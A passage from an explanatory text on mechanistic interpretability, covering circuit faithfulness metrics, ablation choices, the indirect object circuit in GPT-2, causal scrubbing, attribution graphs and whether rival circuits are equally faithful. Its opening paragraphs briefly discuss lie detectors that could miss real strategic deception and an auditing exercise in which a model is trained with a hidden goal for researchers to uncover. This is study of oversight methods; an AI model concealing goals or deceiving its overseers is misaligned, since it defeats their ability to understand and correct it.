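Gao also argues that progress towards the ambitious goal can be measured. Every current method scores zero on the strictest available tests, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, and researchers can use weaker tests in the meantime. The 2022 circuit for indirect object identification contained over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. For behaviours of similar complexity, his team has found circuits of about six channels and neurons, which a person can often understand fully in a day.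 But these circuits come from new models that the team trained to have few connections, so the comparison doesn't show that existing models are equally easy to understand.

The commenter who doubts that people can keep all the detail in mind also doubts that an approximate account would be reliable enough. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate, and some attention heads work against the model's answer. If "ambitious" just means getting as far as possible despite such problems, the commenter sees little difference from the pragmatic approach.

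Practical tests can also mislead. The DeepMind team warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a test by catching models that openly write that they should lie, yet miss real strategic deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability requires extra resources but has to compete with methods that never look inside the model. Research then survives if it outperforms those methods, whether or not it increased anyone's understanding.

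However, proxy tasks can test understanding directly. In one that the DeepMind team recommends, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. This resembles a test of simulatability, but the colleagues are looking for a fact about the model that its ordinary outputs may not reveal.

Much of the dispute is about which tasks an interpretation should be usable for. The pragmatists choose tasks they can state and measure today. Gao wants interpretations that will also help with later models and questions nobody has asked yet. Researchers could test part of his case by giving people an interpretation of one model and measuring whether it helps them predict or correct its successor.

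## How is the faithfulness of a circuit measured?

A circuit can be easy to use even if it leaves out components that the behaviour depends on. To check for this, researchers switch off, or *ablate*, everything outside the circuit, run the network, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The result shows whether the circuit can produce the right outputs on its own, but not whether anyone has described its steps correctly.

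### Zero, mean and resampled values

A component always has some activation, so a researcher who ablates it has to choose a replacement value. *Zero ablation* sets the activation to 0. *Mean ablation* sets it to its average over a reference set of inputs. *Resample ablation* replaces it with the component's activation on another input, often a random one, and is therefore an interchange intervention.

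Suppose we claim that h₁ and its two connections are the small absolute-value network's circuit for positive inputs. We test this on the input 4 by ablating h₂. The reference set is −4, −2, 2 and 4, on which h₂ has the values 4, 2, 0 and 0.

| Ablation | h₂ becomes | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 |
| Zero | 0 | 4 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Resample | 4, 2, 0 or 0 | 8, 6, 4 or 4 |

Zero ablation supports the claim and the other two count against it. The disagreement comes from the negative numbers in the reference set. If we remove them, h₂ is 0 throughout and all three methods give 4.

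Zero ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. Suppose a component adds 10 to the running total on every input, and later components rely on that constant. The constant carries no information about the input, but setting it to 0 still disturbs the output. The other two methods leave it at 10. Wang, Variengien and colleagues chose mean ablation in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) partly for this reason, after finding that zero ablation gave noisy results.

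*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling. Researchers usually want to test whether a component's activation contains anything about this particular input that matters for the task, and swapping in the activation from a random input tests that directly. An average may be a value that no input produces, such as 1.5 for h₂ above, and a later unit that responds only to values over 3 would never respond to it.

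### Turning the result into a score

For language models, the usual measure of behaviour is the *logit difference*. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the right word's logit minus the logit of a particular wrong word.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the faithfulness of a circuit *C* to a network *N* as

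f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here *m* is the logit difference and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, the circuit has 3, and the fully ablated model has 2 because the replacement values happen to favour the right word. The score is (3 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.5. Without subtracting the baseline, the score would be 3/4, which would credit the circuit with performance that the fully ablated model also has.

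A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model. Scores can also be below 0. They can be above 1 too, since a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer.

### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A simple algorithm can do this by finding all the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes.

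| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
| Induction | Record the same position by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | Pass this signal on, so that the name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
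| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Take over from the name movers if someone ablates them |

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with a method they call *path patching*. They replaced a head's activation with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the paths that lead to the output without passing through other heads. Patching three of the heads sharply lowered the logit difference, and they called these heads the name movers. They then looked for the heads that influence the name movers, and so on towards the input.

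They also tested what the heads do by calculating what each name mover would output if it attended perfectly to a name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

To score the circuit, they replaced all activations outside it with their averages over sentences containing three different names. These averages keep the information that a name should come next, but not which one. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit had 87% of the model's performance. This ratio is calculated without subtracting a baseline. If the fully ablated model had a logit difference of 1, for example, subtracting that from both values would lower the score to 82%.

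The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

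### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. A circuit without the backup heads could therefore score well but wrongly predict the effect of ablating the name movers.

Wang and colleagues explain the problem with a model that runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, side by side and gives the right answer if either succeeds. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but the model also uses C₂. They therefore add a second criterion. A circuit *C* is *complete* if, for every set *K* of its components,

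|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small, where *M* is the full model and *F* is the average logit difference. In other words, the circuit and the model should still behave alike after both suffer the same damage. C₁ fails when *K* is the whole of C₁, because the circuit then has nothing left while the model still has C₂.

A complete circuit may contain components that do nothing, and the full model is always complete. A circuit is *minimal* if every component *v* makes a difference in some situation, meaning that for some set *K* of other components,

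|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. The extra set is necessary because of backups. In the circuit made up of C₁ and C₂, removing a component of C₁ changes nothing until C₂ is gone.

The indirect object circuit did better on minimality than on completeness. Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of *K*. Testing completeness on every subset of 26 heads is infeasible, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes, and subsets that they built up head by head to make the mismatch as large as possible. The mismatches were small for random subsets and whole classes, but one subset from the head-by-head search had a mismatch of 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference. The subsets from this search usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

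A good faithfulness score does not show that a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers had a logit difference only 0.1 from the model's, closer than the full circuit's. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads showed that the smaller circuit was less complete than the full one, but both did about equally badly under the search.

The study also did not examine the MLPs, although ablating all those after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task.

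### How the method changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then rescored the indirect object circuit in several ways.

Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Ablating a head sends the replacement value to every later component, while ablating a connection sends it to only one. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections, so ablating connections is arguably the fairer test, but at the specified word positions it gave a median score well above 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ignoring word positions also lowered the scores. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%.

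The score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. If we average the logit differences first, the score is 2/2.5, or 80%. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order would have given them a much higher score.

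Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between sentences. A few were in the tens of thousands of percent, because the score becomes very large when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while overshooting on some sentences and falling short on others.

Some of this sensitivity reflects a real difference in what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only positional information, which is the same for every input. Under zero ablation, this connection belongs to the circuit because the model fails without it. Under resample ablation, it doesn't, because the replacement value is identical to the original.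 An earlier study had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer and gave lower scores to three automatic search methods that relied on resampling. Judged against the resampling circuit, and with two of the methods adapted to ablate connections, all three scored perfectly.

The same choice arises for the indirect object circuit. Zero ablation is suitable if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should only explain the choice between the two names. A complete claim about a circuit therefore has the form

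*C* is faithful to *M* on the inputs *D*, under the ablation *A*, by the measure *m*.

This makes disagreements between studies easier to resolve, but it doesn't justify all of them. For example, the choice to average before or after dividing doesn't reflect any difference in what a circuit should explain.

### Benchmarks and margins of error

MIB fixes these choices so that researchers can compare search methods fairly. It pairs each input with a fixed second input, and ablation replaces activations with those from the second input's run. The benchmark also scores methods across many circuit sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them, so that researchers can't improve a method's score by choosing a favorable size.

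Mueller and colleagues noticed that earlier studies had used "faithfulness" for two different goals, finding the components that help with a task and finding everything that affects it. They give each goal its own measure. If f(Cₖ) is the score of the circuit with a proportion *k* of the connections, the two measures are

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk,

where *k* runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a method's circuits score 1.4 at half of the sizes and 0.6 at the other half. CPR is 1.0, which looks like a perfect match, but CMD is 0.4, because it counts doing better than the model as an error too.

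The next table gives CMD for the indirect object task in two models. The best possible CMD is 0. The last column is for a third model, trained to contain a known circuit. This column gives the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from that circuit above one from outside it, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Search method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
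| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Ablate each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Estimate those effects from gradients, in several steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Learn which connections to keep | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Follow similar activations, without interventions | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Ablating each connection in turn is the most direct method. It did best on GPT-2 but poorly on the other two models. Mueller and colleagues suggest it did poorly because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together.

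The last column also gives a reason to be cautious about CMD. Gradient estimates and similar activations identified the known circuit equally well, although their CMD scores on GPT-2 and Qwen were far apart. This is only suggestive, because the known circuit is in a different model. Even the best method in the benchmark scored 0.81 on the known circuit, so it ranked many connections wrongly.

Scores were worse on harder tasks. On Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, the best CMD was 0.01 for identifying indirect objects and 0.18 for answering difficult school science questions.

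Later work has improved the search. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on MIB, reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) found that circuits can be smaller but equally faithful if they specify positions by role, such as "subject".

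Asiaee proposes a way to attach a margin of error to a faithfulness score that remains valid even if researchers watch the results come in and stop when they are satisfied. The method needs far fewer runs when the results vary little. In a test on GPT-2 small, it took 357 runs to establish, with 95% confidence, that a 13-head version of the indirect object circuit recovers at least 95% of the model's performance, while a simpler bound could not establish this in 2,000 runs.

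However, a circuit of only three name movers also recovered 96% in this test. The test ran the model on a corrupted sentence and restored the chosen heads' activations from a run on the original sentence. In the original run, the rest of the model had already computed which name to copy, so the restored activations contained the answer. The score is precise, but it can't show that three heads are enough to do the task. Asiaee acknowledges that the method certifies the estimate but not the choice of measure. Barez and colleagues list evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems.

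### Causal scrubbing

An ablation score depends on which parts of the network a circuit includes, not on what those parts are claimed to compute. A circuit that includes both hidden units of the absolute-value network scores 100% however the units are described, because there is nothing left to ablate. *Causal scrubbing*, a method Redwood Research introduced, also tests claims about what each part computes.

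Suppose a model takes three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is above 3. According to our hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D outputs "yes" if either check succeeds. Part C also feeds into D, but under the hypothesis its value doesn't matter. Scrubbing replaces every activation that the hypothesis allows us to replace.

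1. Choose a reference input at random, such as (5, 1, 7). The answer is "yes".
2. Start from the output and work backwards. D should carry only the answer, so replace the reference with any input that has the same answer, such as (2, 6, 4).
3. On (2, 6, 4), A's check should fail. Choose any input whose first number is not above 3, such as (1, 9, 8), and give A that first number. A should ignore the other two numbers, so take them from a random input, such as (7, 0, 3). A now runs on (1, 0, 3).
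4. B's check should succeed on (2, 6, 4). By the same procedure, B might run on (4, 8, 6).
5. Run C on a random input.
6. Let D combine the three results, and compare the output with the right answer for the reference. Repeat many times and average.

No part has received the reference input, but if the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before. If A also uses the third number, or if D depends on C, performance will drop.

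Suppose someone claims that h₁ in the absolute-value network records only whether *x* is positive. Scrubbing may then replace the value of h₁ for the input 5 with its value for the input 2. The output falls from 5 to 2, so the claim fails.

The test depends only on which inputs are equivalent under the hypothesis, not on how those inputs are labeled. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" throughout therefore changes neither the result nor the mechanism.

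Redwood Research tested the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. A score of 100% meant that scrubbing did not hurt the model's performance, and 0% meant that the model did no better than if its answers were unrelated to the inputs. One claim was about which three heads pass the important information to the output, and two more were about how those heads get it. The first claim scored 88% when combined with one of the other two and 84% when combined with the other. All three together scored 72%, because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements and so has more ways to fail.

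The team also tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model, and the account recovered only 35% of performance. They raised this to 86% by adding details to the account, such as that the heads can match three consecutive words or word fragments instead of one. An ablation score for the heads alone would not have shown that the original account was too simple.

A false hypothesis can still pass scrubbing. The test can't separate two features that always occur together in the data, a weakness it shares with other tests in the puzzle of the two equal inputs. It can also overrate an account that ignores components working against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers, because scrubbing removes their influence and the resulting gain can hide a loss elsewhere. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever this changes the score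 most.

The scores are also hard to interpret. In a comment a few months after publication, one author regretted thinking they knew what a score such as 50% meant. An explanation with that score could be mostly right but omit many small factors, or it could be basically wrong. In a later comment, an author called the method the most reasonable available measure of how much an explanation covers, but doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a realistic model. The poor scores were part of why the team stopped working on interpretability.

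### Attribution graphs describe a substitute

Ablation and scrubbing test claims about the original network. Some recent methods first build a more readable substitute for the network and then find circuits in the substitute. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, which was used to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

The method replaces the model's MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*. A *transcoder* reads the input to an MLP and predicts its output using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The model with its MLPs replaced is called the *replacement model*.

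The replacement model's outputs often differ from the original model's. In tests on an 18-layer model, the replacement model built with the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, chose the same next word or word fragment as the original on 50% of prompts. The prompts were fairly hard because the researchers had excluded those on which the original was more than 80% confident.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*. They add a correction for the transcoder's error at each layer and freeze the original model's attention patterns, so that all activations and outputs match the original's on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the features work as the original model does.

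An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the corrections and the possible outputs. The strength of an edge is the activation of the first node multiplied by the weight that connects it to the second. The total input to each feature is the sum of its incoming edges. The researchers then prune the graph, typically to a tenth of its nodes, and the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

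The graph therefore directly describes the substitute, and can be perfectly faithful to it but wrong about the original model. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues treat the graph as a source of hypotheses and test them by intervening on the original. In the addition example, they reversed the features for "ends in 6", and Claude answered 98 instead of 95. It kept the tens digit but apparently added 9 to 9, which fits the graph's separate routes for the size of the sum and its last digit. Reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 would have given 92, so the graph correctly predicted which digit would change but not its new value.

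The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The researchers also made matching changes to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The differences grew with each further layer, especially in the sizes of the changes, so a claim about one step in a graph is safer than a claim about a long chain of steps.

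Because attention is frozen, an attribution graph shows what information moved between words but not why the model attended where it did. In the indirect object circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend, so an attribution graph would miss the step that selects "Mary" over "John".

### Right outputs from a different mechanism

A cross-layer transcoder can skip steps in the original model's computation. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how their test model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model amplifies the signal step by step, the simpler graph misrepresents that mechanism.

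*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model that computes logical functions by a known method. The transcoder can turn a circuit of several successive steps into a sum of single-step circuits with the same outputs. For example, suppose a model computes "A and B" in its first layer and combines the result with C in its second. A transcoder feature in the first layer could compute

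max(0, A + B + C − 2),

which is 1 only when all three are true, and contribute it directly to the second layer's output. The answer is always right, but it no longer depends on the intermediate result. If we change "A and B" from true to false between the layers, the original's answer changes and the substitute's doesn't.

A transcoder for a single layer has less freedom, because it has to reproduce the real activations after each step. A preliminary note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), shows that it can still be unfaithful. The original network takes the absolute value of each number in a list, using a separate copy of the same small network for each number. A transcoder trained on random lists learned the same solution. When Olah repeated one list in the training data, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, the transcoder learned a new feature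 that recognised this list and produced the whole answer for it.

The original has no such feature. The transcoder learns one because its training rewards keeping few features active, and one memorised answer replaces three separate calculations. Suppose the feature computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to all three places. For (1, 1, 1), it correctly gives 1 in each place. For (0.9, 1, 1), the original gives 0.9, 1 and 1, but the transcoder gives 0.9 in each place unless other features compensate.

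Small changes to the input reveal the error, which doesn't show in the outputs on the repeated list. In the original, changing one number affects only the matching output, while in the transcoder it affects all three. Olah therefore added a penalty for any difference between the two networks' *Jacobians*, the tables of how strongly each output responds to each input. This removed the memorised feature and left the others slightly distorted. It is unclear how well the penalty would work in a language model. Olah expects that a perfect match of the Jacobians would not be desirable there, because neurons take part in many features at once.

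Even when researchers train the original model to have few connections, as Leo Gao's team did, they still need a substitute, because they have to prune the model to extract a circuit for one task. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the team's main results and presents evidence that the pruned circuits don't match the model's real computation.

### Splitting up the original weights

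*Parameter decomposition*, which Dan Braun and colleagues proposed in 2025, splits the network's weights into components that must add up to the original weights, instead of training a substitute. We can split the small absolute-value network like this.

| | Into h₁ | Into h₂ | Out of h₁ | Out of h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Component Q | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

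P handles positive inputs and Q handles negative ones. Together they make up the original network, with no weights missing, so there are no reconstruction errors to correct.

Requiring the components to add up to the original weights isn't enough to identify a mechanism. Two components that each contain half of every weight also meet this requirement, but neither does anything recognisable. With only one of them, the network would return a quarter of the absolute value, because the signal passes through two halved weights. The method therefore adds two criteria, that the components be simple and that each input need as few of them as possible. P and Q do better on the second criterion, because any input needs only one of them but would need both halves.

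An input doesn't need a component if ablating the component leaves the output unchanged. We can check that Q is idle on the input 4 by removing Q's weights and seeing that the output stays at 4. For a language model, researchers again have to decide which inputs to test, how much of a component to remove at once, and how large a change in the output to accept.

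## Can rival circuits be equally faithful?

An ablation score shows how well one proposed circuit performs, but not whether a very different circuit would perform just as well. An interpretation is *identifiable* if the accepted tests single it out from all its rivals.

### A network with two routes to one answer

A network with four hidden units can compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when its two inputs, *a* and *b*, differ:

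u₁ = max(0, a − b), u₂ = max(0, b − a), v₁ = a + b, v₂ = max(0, a + b − 1),

y = ½u₁ + ½u₂ + ½v₁ − v₂.

The network answers 1 if y is above ¼, and 0 otherwise.

| a, b | u₁ | u₂ | v₁ | v₂ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

There are 16 ways to keep some of the hidden units and set the others to zero. Six of them, including the one that keeps all four units, give the right answer on every input. In two of the six, every remaining unit is necessary. One keeps only u₁ and u₂, and the other keeps only v₁ and v₂. Both circuits are perfectly faithful by the ablation test, but they share no units.

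They also work differently. The first circuit computes "a and not b" and "b and not a", and outputs 1 if either is true. The second computes "a or b" and "a and b", and outputs 1 if "a or b" is true and "a and b" is false.

Even after choosing a circuit, we can describe it in more than one way. On ordinary inputs, u₁ and u₂ are never both 1, so the last step of the first circuit could be "or" or "exclusive or". These are different claims, because they imply different outputs if both units were 1. We can test which is right by running the circuit on (1, 0) and replacing u₂ with its value from the run on (0, 1). Then y is ½ + ½ = 1, so the circuit outputs 1, and the last step is "or".

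### Listing every explanation

Méloux and colleagues looked for such rivals. They trained very small networks on Boolean functions like XOR and searched for explanations that describe a network as a series of logic gates. The networks were small enough for them to list every candidate and test it against the criteria researchers already use.

They searched in two orders. In the first, they looked for a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs, then asked which logic gates its units compute. In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for parts of the network that match the algorithm's variables under interventions. Each order raises two questions about uniqueness.

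| Search order | Could several candidates pass? |
|---|---|
| Circuit first | Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations |
| Algorithm first | Several algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm matched different parts of it |

So there were rivals at every stage, and their number grew dramatically with the size of the network.

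Starting with the algorithm is the stricter approach in the four-unit network. Suppose we match "a and not b" to u₁ and "b and not a" to u₂, run the whole network on (1, 0), and replace u₁'s value with its value from the run on (0, 0). Both of the algorithm's variables are now 0, so it predicts an output of 0. But the network still outputs 1, because v₁ contributes ½. The other algorithm also fails if we replace v₁'s value, because u₁ then supplies the answer. Neither algorithm alone describes the whole network, although a circuit for each passed the ablation test.

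But interventions can't always identify a single location in the network for an algorithm's variables. For example, if a later layer copies the values of u₁ and u₂, we could match the variables to either layer.

### Trying to break the tie

In 2026, other researchers trained a small network with two hidden layers on XOR, listed its subcircuits, and tried a series of tests to find the best one. Several sets of neurons gave the right answer on all four inputs, and many of these sets didn't contain one another. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one, because some circuits had the same number of connections in different arrangements. Two sets of neurons, A and B, were the strongest candidates.

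The researchers first added noise to the inputs, and every subcircuit began to disagree with the full network. A gave the same answer as the network more often than B did, but on (0, 0), B's output before rounding to 0 or 1 seemed closer to the network's. They then tried inputs far outside the training data, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), and still couldn't separate the two.

The results also depended on how the researchers trained the network. They had trained the original network on noisy inputs, so its behaviour between the four standard inputs was close to ideal. When they trained another network with almost no noise, the subcircuits' scores differed more, but the rankings were inconsistent. B did better than a third candidate under noise but worse on unfamiliar inputs. Some subcircuits outperformed the full network under noise, so a high score under noise was not a sign of faithfulness.

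They next changed the activations of individual neurons. When they changed neurons that a subcircuit shared with the full network, keeping the values within their normal range, A predicted the effect on the full network slightly better than B did. With extreme values, most subcircuits passed, probably because a tanh unit's output barely changes once its input is large, so those tests were less informative. Changing neurons outside the subcircuit had little effect within the normal range, but extreme values there changed the network's answers whichever subcircuit they were testing. A did better on average, but not by enough to convince the researchers that it was the right explanation.

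Ordinary inputs never produce these extreme values, so the failure with them is only weak evidence against either subcircuit as an account of ordinary behaviour. It is a stronger reason not to use either one to predict what the network will do after damage or a serious hardware error.

Finally, the researchers divided the network into two parts, the subcircuit and everything else. They swapped states between an original run and a run on a different input.

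| Test | What they copied | A good subcircuit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The subcircuit's original state, into the other run | The original answer returns |
| Necessity | The subcircuit's state from the other run, into the original | The original answer disappears |
| Completeness | The original state of everything else, into the other run | The original answer does not return |
| Independence | The state of everything else from the other run, into the original | The original answer remains |

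"Completeness" here refers to a different test from the one Wang and colleagues used on the indirect object circuit, but both tests can reveal a second route outside the circuit.

Several subcircuits scored perfectly on sufficiency and necessity. Only A had the top score on completeness, and it also had the top score on independence. The tests that separated the candidates therefore examined what the rest of the network could do.

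Even with the neurons fixed, several circuits are possible, depending on which connections between the neurons one keeps. Different versions of A had identical scores on all four tests, even when neither version contained the other. The researchers suggested that tests on activations may be unable to distinguish such versions, and that studying the weights may be necessary.

In the four-unit network, the same tests show that the circuit of u₁ and u₂ is sufficient but not necessary. Copying its state from the run on (1, 0) into the run on (0, 0) changes the answer to 1, but after the reverse swap, v₁ still produces the answer 1. The circuit of v₁ and v₂ has the same scores. This tie is accurate, because the network uses both circuits.

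### Different circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the circuits they find. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* to find out whether circuits that look different also work differently. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

The main task was copying. Each prompt contained five unrelated words and a sixth, then ten other words, then the first five again, and the model had to predict the sixth. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training data. They made one set of prompts for each band and a fifth set that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. Their search removed a connection if resample-ablating it barely changed the output. They ran the search three times per set in each model,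 with new prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits differed a great deal. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either. In the largest model, overlap averaged 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search, and little came from the band.

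To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections that appeared in the circuits for all five sets of prompts, then added those that appeared for only one set. If a connection found only with rare words helped specifically with rare words, it should help much less with common ones. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the set where they were found and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other sets was 81–97% of the gain on the original set. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five sets alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

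Makou and colleagues also swapped internal states between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output changed to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. But these scores come from late layers, where the models may already have computed the answer. The scores are therefore good evidence that the models store the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but weaker evidence that the models compute it by the same steps.

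The transfer test is useful only if some pairs of circuits fail it, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first word of the prompt determined whether a model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six of the models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The average overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the method can detect separate mechanisms, at least in this simple case.

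The researchers found similar transfer results in the Pythia models on a second task, subject-verb agreement, but they ran fewer tests on it.

Makou and colleagues consider three reasons why the circuits vary. The search may be unstable, several minimal circuits may work equally well, or the model may contain several independent pathways. They say their results directly support the first two, and that testing the third would require ablating several circuits at once.

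Another of their results limits how independent such pathways could be. When they removed a circuit's connections and kept all the others, accuracy on the copying task fell to 0% for 69 of the 75 circuits and to under half a percent for the rest. So no second circuit could do the task without at least one of the removed connections. In the four-unit network, by contrast, v₁ and v₂ still give every answer after u₁ and u₂ are removed. The alternative circuits in the Pythia models seem to share a core and differ in the connections around it.

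The way researchers score circuits can hide this. One method keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if any of its connections is in the circuit. With this method, the connections common to all five sets looked 22 to 85 percentage points more accurate than when Makou and colleagues kept only the selected connections. A researcher using it could think this shared core was complete and miss that it needed other connections, or that different ones could complete it.

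The evidence doesn't rule out finer differences. The search included or excluded each connection for all positions in the prompt at once, and it didn't cover features inside components. Two bands could therefore use the same connection at different positions or to carry different information.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes similar instability in GPT-2 small, where changing the search settings yields many different circuits. Without a transfer test, we can't tell whether these circuits are real rivals or versions of one mechanism.

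### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some places matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. It cites studies that found plausible saliency maps, features, circuits and causal abstractions in networks with random weights. It also runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised BERT model and finds parts of the activations that correlate with whether a sentence is positive or negative.

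Correcting for the number of comparisons removes those correlations. The paper also describes harder cases, where results are much better than chance but no better than the same method achieves on a randomised copy of the network. It therefore recommends comparing every finding with such copies. A researcher can randomise all the weights, randomise only one block, or use an earlier training checkpoint, depending on which alternative explanation needs testing.

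A search over many subcircuits is likely to find some that compute the right function by chance. If 1,000 subcircuits each gave random, independent answers to the four XOR inputs, about 1,000/16, or 63, would compute XOR. Real subcircuits aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. All 63 would compute XOR on those inputs, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned to use them.

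The paper distinguishes two causes of non-identifiability. In *underspecification*, the data are too limited to choose between explanations. For example, if u₁ and u₂ are never both 1, the last step could be "or" or "exclusive or". In *overdetermination*, several mechanisms are each sufficient for the behaviour, like the two routes in the four-unit network. The paper recommends restricting the permitted explanations to reduce underspecification, and using more targeted interventions to deal with overdetermination. In the XOR example, interventions helped with both problems. One swap showed that the last step was "or", and another revealed the second route.

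Random networks are a useful check against chance, but they can't help us decide between two circuits that both disappear when we randomise the weights, because both may be results of training.

### Does a network have one true explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has only one ur-explanation, the ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it learned. They defend this claim with a version of the *no miracles argument*, which Putnam made famous in the philosophy of science. According to this argument, scientific theories make many accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. The theories are therefore probably approximately true, and the things they describe probably exist.

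Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument twice:

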